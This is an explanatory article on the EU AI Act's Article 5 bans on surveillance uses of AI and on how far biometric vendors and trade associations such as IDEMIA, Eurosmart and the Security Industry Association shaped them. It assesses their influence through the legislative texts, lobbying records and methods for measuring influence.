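# Surveillance technology vendors, police forces and the prohibited practices of the EU AI Act

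## The AI Act's bans and how the law was made

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, as a regulation, directly binds companies and public authorities in every member state. Most of the Act sets conditions for selling and using AI, but Article 5 bans certain uses. Several of these are forms of surveillance, such as police cameras that identify people by their faces as they walk down a street. Most of the surveillance bans have exceptions. From 2020 onwards, companies that sell such technology, police bodies, national governments and civil-rights groups argued over how wide the bans and exceptions should be, and the text changed considerably between the first draft and the last. It is much less clear how far the companies caused those changes, since governments often wanted similar things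 for their own reasons.

### Four levels of risk

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do, into what the European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes as four levels. Article 5 bans the uses in the top level, "unacceptable risk". The second level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, log what the system does, document how it works and make sure that a person can oversee it. This level includes CV-sorting software, credit scoring and several biometric systems, which work from bodily traits such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The third level covers systems such as chatbots, whose makers mainly have to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters, video games and most other AI face no new rules.

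The border between the top two levels matters most to vendors of surveillance technology. Nobody in the EU may lawfully put a product to a banned use, the top level, but vendors can sell products in the second level if they do the required paperwork. For biometric systems, an amending law of July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027.

When negotiators could not agree to ban a type of biometric system under Article 5, they usually made it subject to the lighter high-risk rules instead. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), a note to the member states' ambassadors, shows that the compromise put most emotion recognition, most biometric categorisation and all identification from recorded footage on the high-risk list. Under Article 6 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a provider that thinks its listed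 system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, can document that view and avoid the high-risk duties. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

### What Article 5 bans

Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the same amending law that postponed the high-risk duties, added two more, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and carry the letters (ba) and (bb). The full list now runs:

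- (a) manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- (b) exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect;
- (ba) generating realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without their consent;
- (bb) generating child sexual abuse material;
- (c) social scoring, where a rating of someone's behaviour or personality leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
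- (d) predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- (e) untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build face recognition databases;
- (f) inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- (g) biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their bodily data, to deduce traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
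- (h) real-time remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, with listed exceptions.

The Commission counts nine bans because it treats the two on sexual material as one. Vendors and police forces fought over points (d) to (h), of which only (h) was in the first draft.

A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover. The higher figure is the maximum, with proportionate treatment for small firms, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page. The percentage therefore matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The governments' negotiating mandate had set the percentage at 6.5%. For public bodies such as police forces, Article 99 lets each member state decide how far they can be fined.

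Authorities could enforce the bans from 2 August 2025, six months after the bans took effect. In early 2026, when the think tank Future of Privacy Forum published *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any action under Article 5. At that point the meaning of the bans rested on the wording of the law and on non-binding guidelines that the Commission issued on 4 February 2025.

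### How face recognition works

Facial recognition software first finds a face in an image and computes a template from it. A template is a list of numbers, commonly a few hundred, designed so that photographs of the same person give more similar lists than photographs of different people. The software compares two faces by measuring how close their templates are, which gives a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match. Lowering the threshold makes the system match more strangers by mistake, known as false matches, while raising it makes the system miss more of the people it should recognise.

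The next step depends on how many templates the software compares. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide from a European network of digital-rights groups that campaigned for a complete ban, distinguishes two cases. In one-to-one comparison, or biometric verification, the system checks a person's claimed identity against a single stored template, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate opens. In one-to-many comparison, or identification, the system searches a reference database, such as a short police watchlist or a national identity register, for whoever is in front of the camera. That person need not do anything or even know about the search. EDRi adds that "many-to-many" would be a more accurate name when the system uses a street camera, because it has to scan everyone who passes to find one suspect.

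When police scan a crowd for a few wanted people, even a small error rate can easily produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that police scan 100,000 passers-by, ten of whom are on a watchlist. If the system catches nine of the ten and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else, it produces nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of its alerts are correct. A real system may do far better or far worse.

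The 0.1% in this example is a rate per person scanned rather than per comparison. With 1,000 faces on the watchlist, the system compares each passer-by 1,000 times. If each comparison had a 0.1% chance of a false match, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match per person would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. Some 63,000 of the 100,000 people would set off an alert. To get back to 100 false alerts, the operator would need a rate of about one in a million per comparison, which means a much stricter threshold and, other things equal, more missed suspects. On a phone, a 0.1% rate would mean only that one stranger in a thousand could unlock it. EDRi makes the same general point, that the likelihood of misidentification grows with the database.

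The Act also separates identification from verification. It defines remote biometric identification as finding out who people are, without their active involvement and typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. It excludes verification on the ground that confirming a claimed identity is likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights. Providers therefore have a reason to label their products as verification. EDRi alleges in its guide that some do so for systems that perform identification, and calls this an apparent marketing tactic, but it names no company.

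The law also distinguishes between real-time and post identification. In real-time identification, capture, comparison and result follow one another without significant delay, and operators may not avoid the rules by adding a short pause. Post identification works on footage that already exists, such as yesterday's CCTV recording, but can use the same templates and matching.

### From proposal to regulation

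The law developed through four texts. Ceraulo and Reis of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office compared the second and third in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin* (2023), just before the final negotiations started. They expected police exemptions to be among the most contentious issues.

| Text | Date | Who adopted it | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | European Commission | Four: manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities, and live identification by police, with exceptions |
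| General approach | 6 December 2022 | Ministers in the Council | The same four, with social scoring extended to private companies and wider police exceptions |
| Parliament position | 14 June 2023 | Full Parliament | The same four, without exceptions for live identification, plus five more: crime prediction, face scraping, sensitive categorisation, emotion recognition in four settings, and most post identification |
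| Political deal | 8–9 December 2023 | Negotiators for Parliament and Council | The eight that began to apply in February 2025 |

The Commission has the near-exclusive right to propose EU laws, and it published its draft in full. Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the national governments sit, must then both approve the same text. (The European Council, where heads of government meet, is a separate body. In October 2020 it had asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI.)

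Inside the Council, officials from the member states go through a draft line by line in working groups, chaired by whichever country holds the six-month presidency. The draft then goes to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, which meets behind closed doors and settles most questions before ministers see them. In mid-November 2022, Europe.Table reported in *AI Act* (2022), the Czech presidency sent round its last compromise and asked Coreper to endorse it on 18 November. Agence Europe, in *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, reported the position as adopted that day. Formally this was early, since ministers were not due to meet until 6 December, but the text was ready. The ministers adopted it unanimously as their general approach, the common position that governments take into talks with Parliament.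 Germany added a written statement, and according to EDRi it had dissented on the police ban.

Ministers debate and vote on legislation in public, and the public could read the general approach once ministers had adopted it. Officials negotiated the text in private, and many of the papers from those negotiations are marked LIMITE, which restricts them to the EU institutions and national governments unless the Council agrees to release them.

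Parliament works more openly. It gives each proposed law to a committee, which appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's amendments and later negotiates on Parliament's behalf. The Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees shared the AI Act, so it had two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Committee sessions, amendments and votes are public, but the meetings in which the rapporteurs look for compromises with the other political groups are not.

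Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, small teams from both meet with the Commission in closed negotiations called trilogues. The AI Act took five. The first four, between 14 June and 24 October 2023, dealt with less controversial parts of the law and explored possible compromises on the bans. Ceraulo and Reis called trilogues "an opaque process with little room for civil society consultation". The governments changed their position shortly before the last trilogue, when their ambassadors, meeting in Coreper on 29 November and 1 December, gave the Council presidency a revised mandate. According to the presidency's later note to the ambassadors, the final list of bans includes the changes that Coreper had already accepted in that mandate. Those two closed meetings therefore mattered at least as much for Article 5 as the final trilogue of 6 to 8 December, which the press followed.

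The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed six bans and described the limits on police identification, but left out the ban on predicting individual crimes. The presidency's note of 26 January 2024, marked LIMITE, includes that ban and describes its wording as "slightly modified".

Negotiators also had to finish the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles in which lawmakers give their reasons. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent legal-information site, explains. A recital's wording can therefore widen or narrow a ban in practice, and it attracts less attention than the article's. Officials brought the AI Act's recitals into line with the agreed articles in January 2024, after the politicians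 had announced their deal.

The substance of the Act was settled before the remaining steps, which took place in public. In January 2024 the presidency asked the ambassadors for authority to promise that the Council would approve the agreed text if Parliament adopted it with no changes except lawyers' corrections. Parliament voted on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and the EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July.

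## What would show that a lobbyist changed the law

Companies, campaigners and police bodies repeatedly sent requests to the lawmakers drafting Article 5, and parts of the final text look much like what some of them had asked for. This resemblance proves little by itself, because the lawmakers may already have intended the same thing.

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), the political scientist Andreas Dür treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. On this definition, a vendor influenced Article 5 if the text would have been different without the vendor's involvement. That includes cases where the vendor prevented a change to the text.

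Access to decision-makers is one of several weaker findings that can be mistaken for influence. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns (2023) counted 1,012 meetings about AI that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had declared by mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them. Corporate Europe Observatory later put the corporate share of MEPs' meetings on the AI Act at 66% for 2023 alone. Yet EDRi had eleven of the meetings that Schyns counted, one more than Meta, and did not get the complete ban on remote biometric identification that it wanted.

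A demand is a specific change to the text that an actor asked for in a dated document or meeting. The actor may have asked for more than it expected to get. A demand matches the adopted text if the two agree, whatever the reason. An attributed change is one credited to a particular actor by a participant or in an internal document. This is a claim about the cause, and it can be mistaken or self-serving.

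### How political scientists measure influence

Process tracing, one of three methods Dür reviews, means reconstructing the steps from a group's request to the decision: what the group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded and whether the group was happy with the result. Maria Green Cowles, for example, used it to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists helped bring about the Single European Act, the treaty behind the EU's single market. She pointed to the group's access to leaders, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions and the timing.

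Process tracing can miss lobbying that took place in private, because the researcher finds a gap in the evidence and may conclude that nothing happened. Dür therefore expects the method to underestimate influence. Researchers also disagree about how much influence counts as a lot. In one case Dür describes, an oil companies' forum fought off a European compensation fund for oil pollution, but the researcher judged it not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions.

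A simpler method is the reputation survey, in which groups rate their own influence or that of others, or outside experts rate it. The answers can reflect every channel of influence, including private ones, but they measure perceived influence. Lobbyists may exaggerate their success to impress members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In research on EU trade policy by Dür and Dirk De Bièvre, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained that the other side had the influence.

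The third method, preference attainment, compares what each group wanted with what it got. Schneider and Baltz, in work that Dür describes, calculated a score that amounts to this:

influence = |ideal − starting position| − |ideal − final position|

The vertical bars mean distance, so a group scores well if the decision moved towards its ideal. Suppose that, on an invented scale from 0 (a complete ban on face recognition) to 10 (no ban), the first draft is at 4 and the final law is at 6. A vendor whose ideal is 8 started 4 points away and finished 2 points away, so it scores 2. A government whose ideal is 7 also scores 2, as does anyone else whose ideal is 6 or higher, including a company that never contacted officials. The score doesn't show who caused the change, which is why Dür expects this method to overestimate influence.

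*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that measured success also depends on whether researchers consider the reversion point, which is what happens if no law passes. Without an AI Act there would be no Article 5, so in the invented example the reversion point is 10. Measured from there, the vendor began and ended 2 points from its ideal, so its score falls to zero. The starting point matters for the real Article 5 too. The final law had more bans than the Commission had proposed and fewer than Parliament wanted, so a vendor that opposed new bans lost if measured from the Commission's draft and gained if measured from Parliament's.

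Studies that measure preference attainment across many laws do not show that business routinely wins. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, argue that business is on the whole less successful than citizen groups, but that it can protect its interests when groups disagree little or when Parliament's role is restricted. Neither condition held for Article 5, because Parliament had an equal say and rights groups openly opposed the industry. An average over many laws cannot show what happened with Article 5, but it is a reason not to assume that vendors got their way.

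An important industry can influence a law without making any demand, because officials may anticipate its objections and avoid provoking them. Dür suspects that the Commission does this with farm lobbies when it considers reforming agricultural subsidies. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) draws on a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic, and reports that leaders of larger organisations felt they got more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. These are leaders' own impressions, mostly useful as a warning that a law matching an industry's wishes may reflect its power even if no demand was recorded. Lobbyists can also get what they want before the first public draft and have no reason to lobby further. A comparison of successive drafts of the AI Act can begin only with the Commission's proposal of April 2021, so it would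 miss anything vendors had already achieved by then.

### Three tests for Article 5

Because process tracing tends to find too little influence and preference attainment too much, Dür recommends combining methods. For a single article with a handful of drafts, this comes down to three questions about each match:

1. Did the demand come before the text moved?
2. Did others with more power want the same thing?
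3. Does anyone who was present credit the actor?

The timing test depends on the date of the first draft containing the new wording, which can be much earlier than formal adoption. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note with which the ambassadors sent their draft to ministers, sets out how the governments' general approach developed. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, wrote a first compromise on Articles 1 to 7. France produced a complete text on 17 June 2022, and the Czech presidency then worked through several more versions. By 8 November 2022 national officials had already discussed the fourth compromise. Eurosmart's *Position paper on proposed amendments on Artificial Intelligence Act*, dated 4 November 2022, came before the adoption but after most of the drafting, and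 it was aimed at a set of amendments in Parliament. A paper that came after the new wording can't have prompted it, but its author may have made the same demand earlier without that coming to light.

Governments vote on EU laws and vendors do not, so a change that a vendor wanted may have come from a more powerful actor. Schyns reports that the Council narrowed the Act's definition of AI, and cites a critic who says that Google had long argued for this. But she also reports that in September 2022 the US government sent the Czech presidency a paper objecting that the definition covered too much. The outcome matches both demands. On policing, Computer Weekly reported that officials from Europol, the EU's police agency, urged the Commission to avoid limits on AI tools for investigations, which is also what a company selling such tools would want. In such cases a vendor may still have helped,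 or may have persuaded the stronger actor in the first place, but showing this requires more evidence than a match between the vendor's demand and the outcome.

Testimony can show that a lobbyist changed the law, depending on who gives it. Lobbyists have an interest in claiming victories, as a police group later did over the AI Act, and officials have an interest in denying that anyone swayed them. Losers may overstate the strength of whoever beat them. An internal document not meant for publication is usually better evidence than a later interview, and the evidence is strongest when the two agree. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes a source in Parliament who called the fight over the national security exemption one of the toughest and said "we lost it". That source may have overstated the other side's strength,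 but the journalists also obtained minutes of an ambassadors' meeting on 18 November 2022, at which France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The testimony and the minutes both point to France.

### The letter of 16 October 2023

On that date the Security Industry Association (2023) and two other trade bodies wrote to the governments of the member states. They objected to the further bans Parliament wanted on live identification, biometric categorisation, inferring emotions at work and searching recorded footage without a judge's permission, and urged governments to support "the Council's approach to Article 5".

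The final law gave them much of this, notably by limiting the ban on live identification to the police and leaving searches of recorded footage legal. But ministers had adopted the Council's approach ten months before the letter, and the associations themselves pointed out that the member states had never proposed bans like Parliament's. The letter therefore cannot have created the governments' position on any of these points.

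The letter might have stiffened the governments' position. In October 2023 they were still negotiating with Parliament and could have given more away than they did. Dür points out that a group can succeed by avoiding an even worse outcome. This kind of success is very hard to verify, because nobody can observe the concessions that governments would have made without the letter. Evidence for it could include minutes of an ambassador repeating the associations' arguments, or an official recalling that the letter had changed a minister's mind. What is known of the next few weeks is consistent only with a limited effect. Within two months the ambassadors had accepted changes to the list of bans, which ended up twice as long as the one the associations had asked them to defend.

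One match between the associations' warnings and the final law does pass the timing test, but it has at least two other plausible sources, and no witness credits the associations. They warned that a ban on inferring emotions could outlaw cameras that detect drowsy drivers, and the final ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons. *Biometrics AI Explained* (2023), a paper from the technology companies' association CCIA, indicates that Parliament's version would have banned such systems outright, so the exception entered the text late. But CCIA had given the same example a month before the letter, along with the associations' other examples of checking children's ages online and detecting deepfakes. Negotiators had also been discussing the bans since the summer and may already have had the exception in mind. Some governments wanted narrower bans in any case. Maggiore and colleagues,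 who do not mention the letter, report that on 29 November Denmark's ambassador wanted any ban on emotion recognition to apply only where there was a risk of discrimination.

### What EU lobbying records contain

The EU's Transparency Register is a public database of organisations that lobby the EU institutions. It lists who they are, what they say they work on and, for many, how much they spend, but not what they asked for. The European Court of Auditors, which examined the register for 2019 to 2022, found that lobbyists had to register before meeting Commissioners, their private offices and the most senior officials, but not before meeting other staff. The rules cover only meetings arranged in advance, not unscheduled phone calls or emails.

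Lobbying disclosure rules cover the Council least, though it did most to shape the exceptions for police. Its staff have no duty to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The member states have promised that their ambassadors and deputy ambassadors will meet only registered lobbyists and will publish those meetings, but the promise applies only while their country holds the presidency and in the six months before. It does not cover the officials in the Council's working groups. National rules might fill some of the gap, but by the time of the audit only eight of the 27 member states had compulsory lobbying registers.

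Parliament's records are better, though they improved too late for most of the AI Act. Until 1 November 2023, five weeks before the final deal, only committee chairs, rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs (the members who negotiate a bill for the other political groups) had to declare their meetings with lobbyists. The rule covered the MEPs who negotiated Article 5, but some declared their meetings only after Schyns had contacted them, and two shadow rapporteurs declared none. The rule did not cover assistants. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists prefer to meet them because assistants and political advisers do the drafting.

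Porche (2025), in *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, an analysis for Transparency International EU, found that MEPs had declared over 30,000 meetings in the first year of the new Parliament, 314% more than in a similar period of the previous one. Porche attributes the increase largely to the new duty on all MEPs and their assistants to declare meetings. If that is right, the old log held perhaps a quarter of the meetings the new one would have captured. Even now, one of the most common descriptions of a meeting is the uninformative "exchange of views", and 88 MEPs had declared nothing. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear*, found that only slightly over half of MEPs enter organisations under their registered names, so researchers cannot reliably match the meetings to the register.

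None of these logs contains the text of a demand, but people can request documents from the EU institutions under the access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001. Lanamäki, in *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines*, used it to obtain documents from the Commission's consultation on its guidelines to the bans. Schyns obtained a paper that Google had sent the Commission in July 2022, as well as minutes of Council meetings, through Sweden's representation in Brussels. Such requests can show when a demand was made, which the timing test requires, but they can't uncover conversations that nobody recorded.

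Schyns's report also shows the limits of what documents of this kind can prove. Corporate Europe Observatory presents it as evidence that technology companies have "reduced safety obligations" in the Act. Schyns is more careful about the Council. She writes that its secrecy makes it hard to establish exactly what happened, although the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect". Her evidence there consists of the companies' access, their demands and outcomes that matched those demands. Her report is mainly about the rules for general-purpose AI, on which Google and Microsoft lobbied heavily, rather than the biometric bans.

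Leaked documents reveal more about the Council's negotiations than any official record. Maggiore and colleagues used more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' closed meetings. They record the governments that asked for each change and the day they asked. This is the best evidence available on the last weeks of the negotiations, but it has a bias. Vendors do not speak at these meetings, so changes will tend to appear in the minutes as government requests even where a company had first persuaded a ministry at home. On 15 November 2023, for example, the French delegation warned that unless the law permitted wider use of the technologies, companies might move to regions where fundamental rights played no role. Maggiore and colleagues do not report whether any company had made that argument to the French government beforehand.

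## The vendors and their trade associations

IDEMIA Public Security is a French company that makes fingerprint, face and iris recognition systems. In its *CSR Report 2025* (2026), which covers its social and environmental conduct, chief executive Matthew Cole promises to keep contributing to regulation "as we did in Europe with the AI Act".

The company had revenue of €711 million in 2025. Travel and transport, mainly border gates and airport systems, brought in 40%, police and justice 40%, and access control for workplaces and other sites 20%. The police business includes fingerprint databases, handheld identity checkers and a video tool that, according to the company, lets officers get through 72 hours of footage in one hour. Live face recognition on the street can therefore account for only part of the roughly €284 million from police and justice. The legal definition of identification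 matters to far more of the business, because a broad one could also cover airport gates and office doors. This probably helps explain why definitions take up so much of the industry's papers.

IDEMIA also works for public bodies that the Act affects. It delivered a fingerprint system to INTERPOL in 1999 and a facial recognition system in 2016. Together with the consulting and software company Sopra Steria, it led the design of the EU's central system for storing and comparing fingerprints and facial images. IDEMIA Public Security (2025) announced the system's launch in August 2025. The company says its contracts last five to ten years on average. Such work brings a supplier's staff into regular contact with interior ministries and EU agencies, and gives them chances to make their case without arranging a lobbying meeting, though whether IDEMIA's staff used those chances is unknown.

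Trade associations published most of the industry's specific demands. Eurosmart, a Brussels association founded in 1995, calls itself the voice of the digital security industry. In 2021 its members included IDEMIA and Thales, a French defence and electronics group that also sells biometric systems, as well as chipmakers such as Infineon and NXP, testing laboratories and research institutes. By then it belonged to several of the Commission's expert groups, on subjects such as product liability and technical standards. The Secure Identity Alliance represents suppliers of identity systems. The Security Industry Association, a much larger American group with the same initials, represents over 1,400 manufacturers and installers of security equipment.

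Two other bodies signed the Security Industry Association's letter of October 2023. ASIS International is a professional association for security managers, with more than 3,000 members in Europe, and the International Biometrics + Identity Association (IBIA) represents companies that sell identification technology. DigitalEurope, a general technology industry association, also lobbied on the biometric bans. An association needs a position that all its members can accept, so its papers may be milder than what any one vendor wanted.

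### From certification to the ban

The associations wrote little about police cameras in their first papers on AI. The Commission's white paper of February 2020, its first outline of an AI law, put remote biometric identification in the high-risk category. *New EU AI strategy puts remote biometric identification in high risk category*, an article on the biometrics trade news site Biometric Update, reports that the white paper drew on guidelines from the High-Level Expert Group, which advised the Commission on AI.

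A month later, Eurosmart was more cautious about face databases than it would be afterwards. *The EP Intergroup on AI and Digital* (2020), a Eurosmart paper welcoming a new cross-party group of MEPs, recommended that one-to-one solutions should prevail over "one-to-n", the association's term for searches against a database. Eurosmart wanted to keep third parties from processing more biometric data than necessary. The recommendation appears in a passage on digital identity, and members that made smart cards had a commercial interest in one-to-one checks, since a card can hold its owner's biometric template. Eurosmart still discouraged the kind of comparison that police watchlists depend on.

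The Commission published its draft law in April 2021 and invited comments. Eurosmart's *Feedback on the proposal for an AI Act* (2021), dated 22 July, is five pages long and mostly covers the definition of AI, cybersecurity certificates and technical standards. In a four-sentence paragraph on live identification, the association pointed out that the ban applied to the police but left companies free to do the same thing, and it questioned the difference. It did not say whether the police should be allowed more or companies less. It also asked the Commission to confirm that unlocking a phone with one's face was not high-risk, and to weigh an AI system's benefits as well as its risks. It warned that buyers could put a harmless product to a banned use, giving the example of live facial recognition for dogs in public places, which might work just as well for tracking people.

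The Secure Identity Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence (IA) Technologies* (2021), posted a week later, contains no objection to the ban. The alliance's main worry was that outside assessors would have to inspect biometric systems before sale, which might expose trade secrets. It warned that developers could respond by bringing weaker versions of their products to Europe. It also asked what the draft meant by training data "free of errors" and wanted the definition of AI to cover newer techniques, so that competitors using them would not escape the rules. Both associations called for a European counterpart to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests biometric algorithms. Eurosmart complained that European companies had to send their algorithms abroad for testing because tenders around the world referred to NIST's results.

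The associations probably said little about the ban because it would have done little harm to vendors' business. Police could still have used live identification in three situations, and searches of recorded footage and private use remained legal. The associations may also have raised objections privately and seen no need to publish them.

By September 2022 a majority in Parliament was forming behind a stricter ban. The liberal group, Renew, joined the Greens and the Social Democrats in supporting a ban on face recognition in public crowds. Tudorache, the Renew member who was one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, had opposed such a ban earlier that year. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* quotes him as saying "the prevailing position in this house is to support the ban".

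Eurosmart's paper of 4 November 2022 is almost entirely about that ban and the definitions behind it. The association named no addressee, but it went through MEPs' amendments by number and recommended which to keep and which to reject. It wanted to keep the Commission's three police exceptions. It opposed two amendments under which any product capable of identifying people would count as remote biometric identification, whatever its purpose. Eurosmart argued that this wording would make nearly every phone and computer a high-risk system, because some of them recognise their owners' faces or irises.

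In June 2023 the full Parliament voted for a complete ban on live identification. The Center for Democracy and Technology still considered the matter far from decided, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*. On 8 September Eurosmart published comments on Parliament's text, again without naming an addressee. Its demand on live identification was now a single line asking lawmakers to "revert to the European Commission's proposal". It also asked them to delete Parliament's ban on exporting remote identification systems and its limits on searching recorded footage.

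Eurosmart now also objected to the phrase "one-to-one", which Parliament had used to describe verification. It argued that many checks compare a person with several stored templates, for instance those of all the passengers who have signed up for a faster route through an airport. It proposed a definition of verification that would include such checks, but the final Act still defines biometric verification as a one-to-one comparison. Eurosmart may have obtained the practical result anyway, because the Act counts identification as remote only when it happens without the person's "active involvement". In 2022 Eurosmart had welcomed an MEP's amendment with a similar test, whether people had consciously cooperated, but this doesn't show where the idea came from, because the amendment already existed.

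Eurosmart asked for the Commission's text, which gave the police narrower exceptions than the governments had already put in their general approach. In October the Security Industry Association and its two partners urged governments to keep the Council's version, but their examples had little to do with policing. The Security Industry Association listed casinos that recognise important customers or gamblers who have asked to be kept out, stadiums that let registered fans in faster, "virtual doorman" services and aids for people who cannot recognise faces. Parliament's ban would have covered private operators as well as the police, and many of the association's members sell to businesses.

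DigitalEurope made a similar argument that autumn. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues*, DigitalEurope feared that broad bans would outlaw investigations of child sexual abuse, the detection of deepfakes, and systems that notice when pilots or drivers are falling asleep. The October letter gives much the same examples. The associations may have coordinated, or each may have looked for the most sympathetic products that a broad ban would cover.

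The associations began to address the ban after Parliament did, which suggests that they were reacting to Parliament. Their papers from 2022 and 2023 came too late to influence the three exceptions in the Commission's 2021 draft, though earlier private lobbying might have done so.

### Eurosmart's four safeguards

In its November 2022 paper, Eurosmart also wrote that it shared the fear of mass surveillance. In return for keeping the exceptions, it proposed four conditions for any police force that used live identification.

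The first condition applied to the police. They would have to justify the system's technical features, including the maximum number of people on the watchlist, and set out who could add or remove names, for what reasons, and when entries would expire. They would also have to open the system's logs to national authorities and follow the guidelines on police use of face recognition issued by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

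The second was a technical cap that would stop the software from holding more names than the police had justified. For example, if a force had justified 500 names for a football final, an officer would not be able to load 50,000 on the day.

Under the third condition, anyone adding or removing a name would need to log in with strong authentication and give a reason. The system would record this in readable logs that nobody could alter or erase, and keep them for at least twelve months.

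The fourth was supervision by the EU. A government would notify the Commission before a system went into service and again if its capabilities changed significantly, for example through a much larger database. It would also report every year to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national representatives. The Board would give an opinion, and the Commission would then conclude whether the system complied with EU law.

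Most of the adopted safeguards are in Article 5(2) to (7) of the Act, but the rules on logs are among the duties for high-risk systems.

| Subject | Eurosmart's offer, November 2022 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | Police justify a maximum size and the software enforces it | No maximum size; national law must limit use in time, place and the people covered |
| Before use | Government sends the Commission its justification and an assessment against the data protection guidelines | Police assess the impact on fundamental rights and register the system; a court or independent authority authorises each use |
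| Logs | Unalterable, kept for at least 12 months | Automatic, kept for at least 6 months |
| Reporting | Annual report to the Board | Police notify national authorities of each use; those authorities report yearly to the Commission, which publishes combined figures |
| Final check | Commission decides whether each deployed system is lawful | No such decision by the Commission |

In urgent cases, police may start before they have the authorisation and request it within 24 hours, and they may register the system afterwards.

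The adopted Act relies mainly on a court or another independent authority to approve each use. Eurosmart's four conditions did not include such approval, but the association wanted to keep the Commission's draft, which already required it. The four conditions would have applied in addition to that requirement.

Few of Eurosmart's additions appear in the final text. Annual reporting is the closest match, although the reports go to a different body. The impact assessment partly overlaps with the justification that Eurosmart wanted from the police. The technical cap, the unalterable logs and the Commission's decision on each system are missing. These were the most distinctive parts of Eurosmart's offer, so it is hard to argue that the negotiators worked from its paper. They did agree, as Eurosmart had suggested, to allow exceptions with conditions, but the Commission had proposed a version of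 that eighteen months before Eurosmart wrote.

The offer was stricter than the Act in some respects, particularly the supervision by the Commission and the longer storage of logs. One obvious weakness was that the police would have chosen the maximum size of the watchlist themselves, and the paper suggests no upper limit. A smaller watchlist would mean fewer false matches, but the cameras would still scan the faces of just as many passers-by.

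Some of the conditions might have suited established vendors, because a company like IDEMIA, which spends €70 million a year on research and development, could build enforced caps and secure logs more easily than a small competitor. Most of the paperwork would have fallen on police forces and governments. This doesn't make the proposals bad, and Eurosmart may well have believed in them.

Eurosmart had dropped the offer by September 2023. Its comments on Parliament's text repeat several arguments from the 2022 paper, often in nearly the same words, but include none of the four conditions. The association gave no reason, but a plausible one is that its audience had changed. In November 2022 MEPs were still choosing between amendments, and a compromise might have won some of them over. Ten months later Parliament had voted, and governments that opposed the full ban were negotiating with it directly.

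### What the industry claimed afterwards

IDEMIA made its boldest claim about its role in the AI Act to potential customers. In IDEMIA Public Security's *AI Act's Impact on Law Enforcement*, an interview on the company's website, chief technology officer Vincent Bouatou says the company was "fully engaged in the development of the regulations as the voice of the industry". He says this sets IDEMIA apart from competitors, and he recommends it to police forces as a European supplier that complies with the new law. He does not name any amendment the company asked for, official it met or wording it changed. The interview, which dates from after Parliament's vote in March 2024, is therefore evidence that IDEMIA took part and wanted police forces to know it, but not that it secured any particular change.

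Spending data would not fill this gap, because the EU's Transparency Register does not record what a company asked for. LobbyFacts, a website that analyses the register, also warns that registrants declare almost all of the data themselves and that it may be unverified.

The Security Industry Association commented on the deal in *EU Passes AI Act* (2023) on 11 December, two days after the negotiators announced it. It welcomed the avoidance of a "sweeping, categorical ban" on biometric identification as a step in the right direction. It was also pleased that the limits on categorisation had become more specific and that user verification would not fall under the high-risk rules. It wrote that the EU institutions had made progress on points in its October letter to the Commission and Parliament's main negotiators and to governments. But it did not say that the letter had changed anything, and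 it mentioned in the same sentence that many other industries had given their views.

The association's restraint is mild evidence against a large effect, since an association has good reason to tell its fee-paying members that it won. The evidence is only mild because the association had not seen the final wording and was waiting for the technical work to finish.

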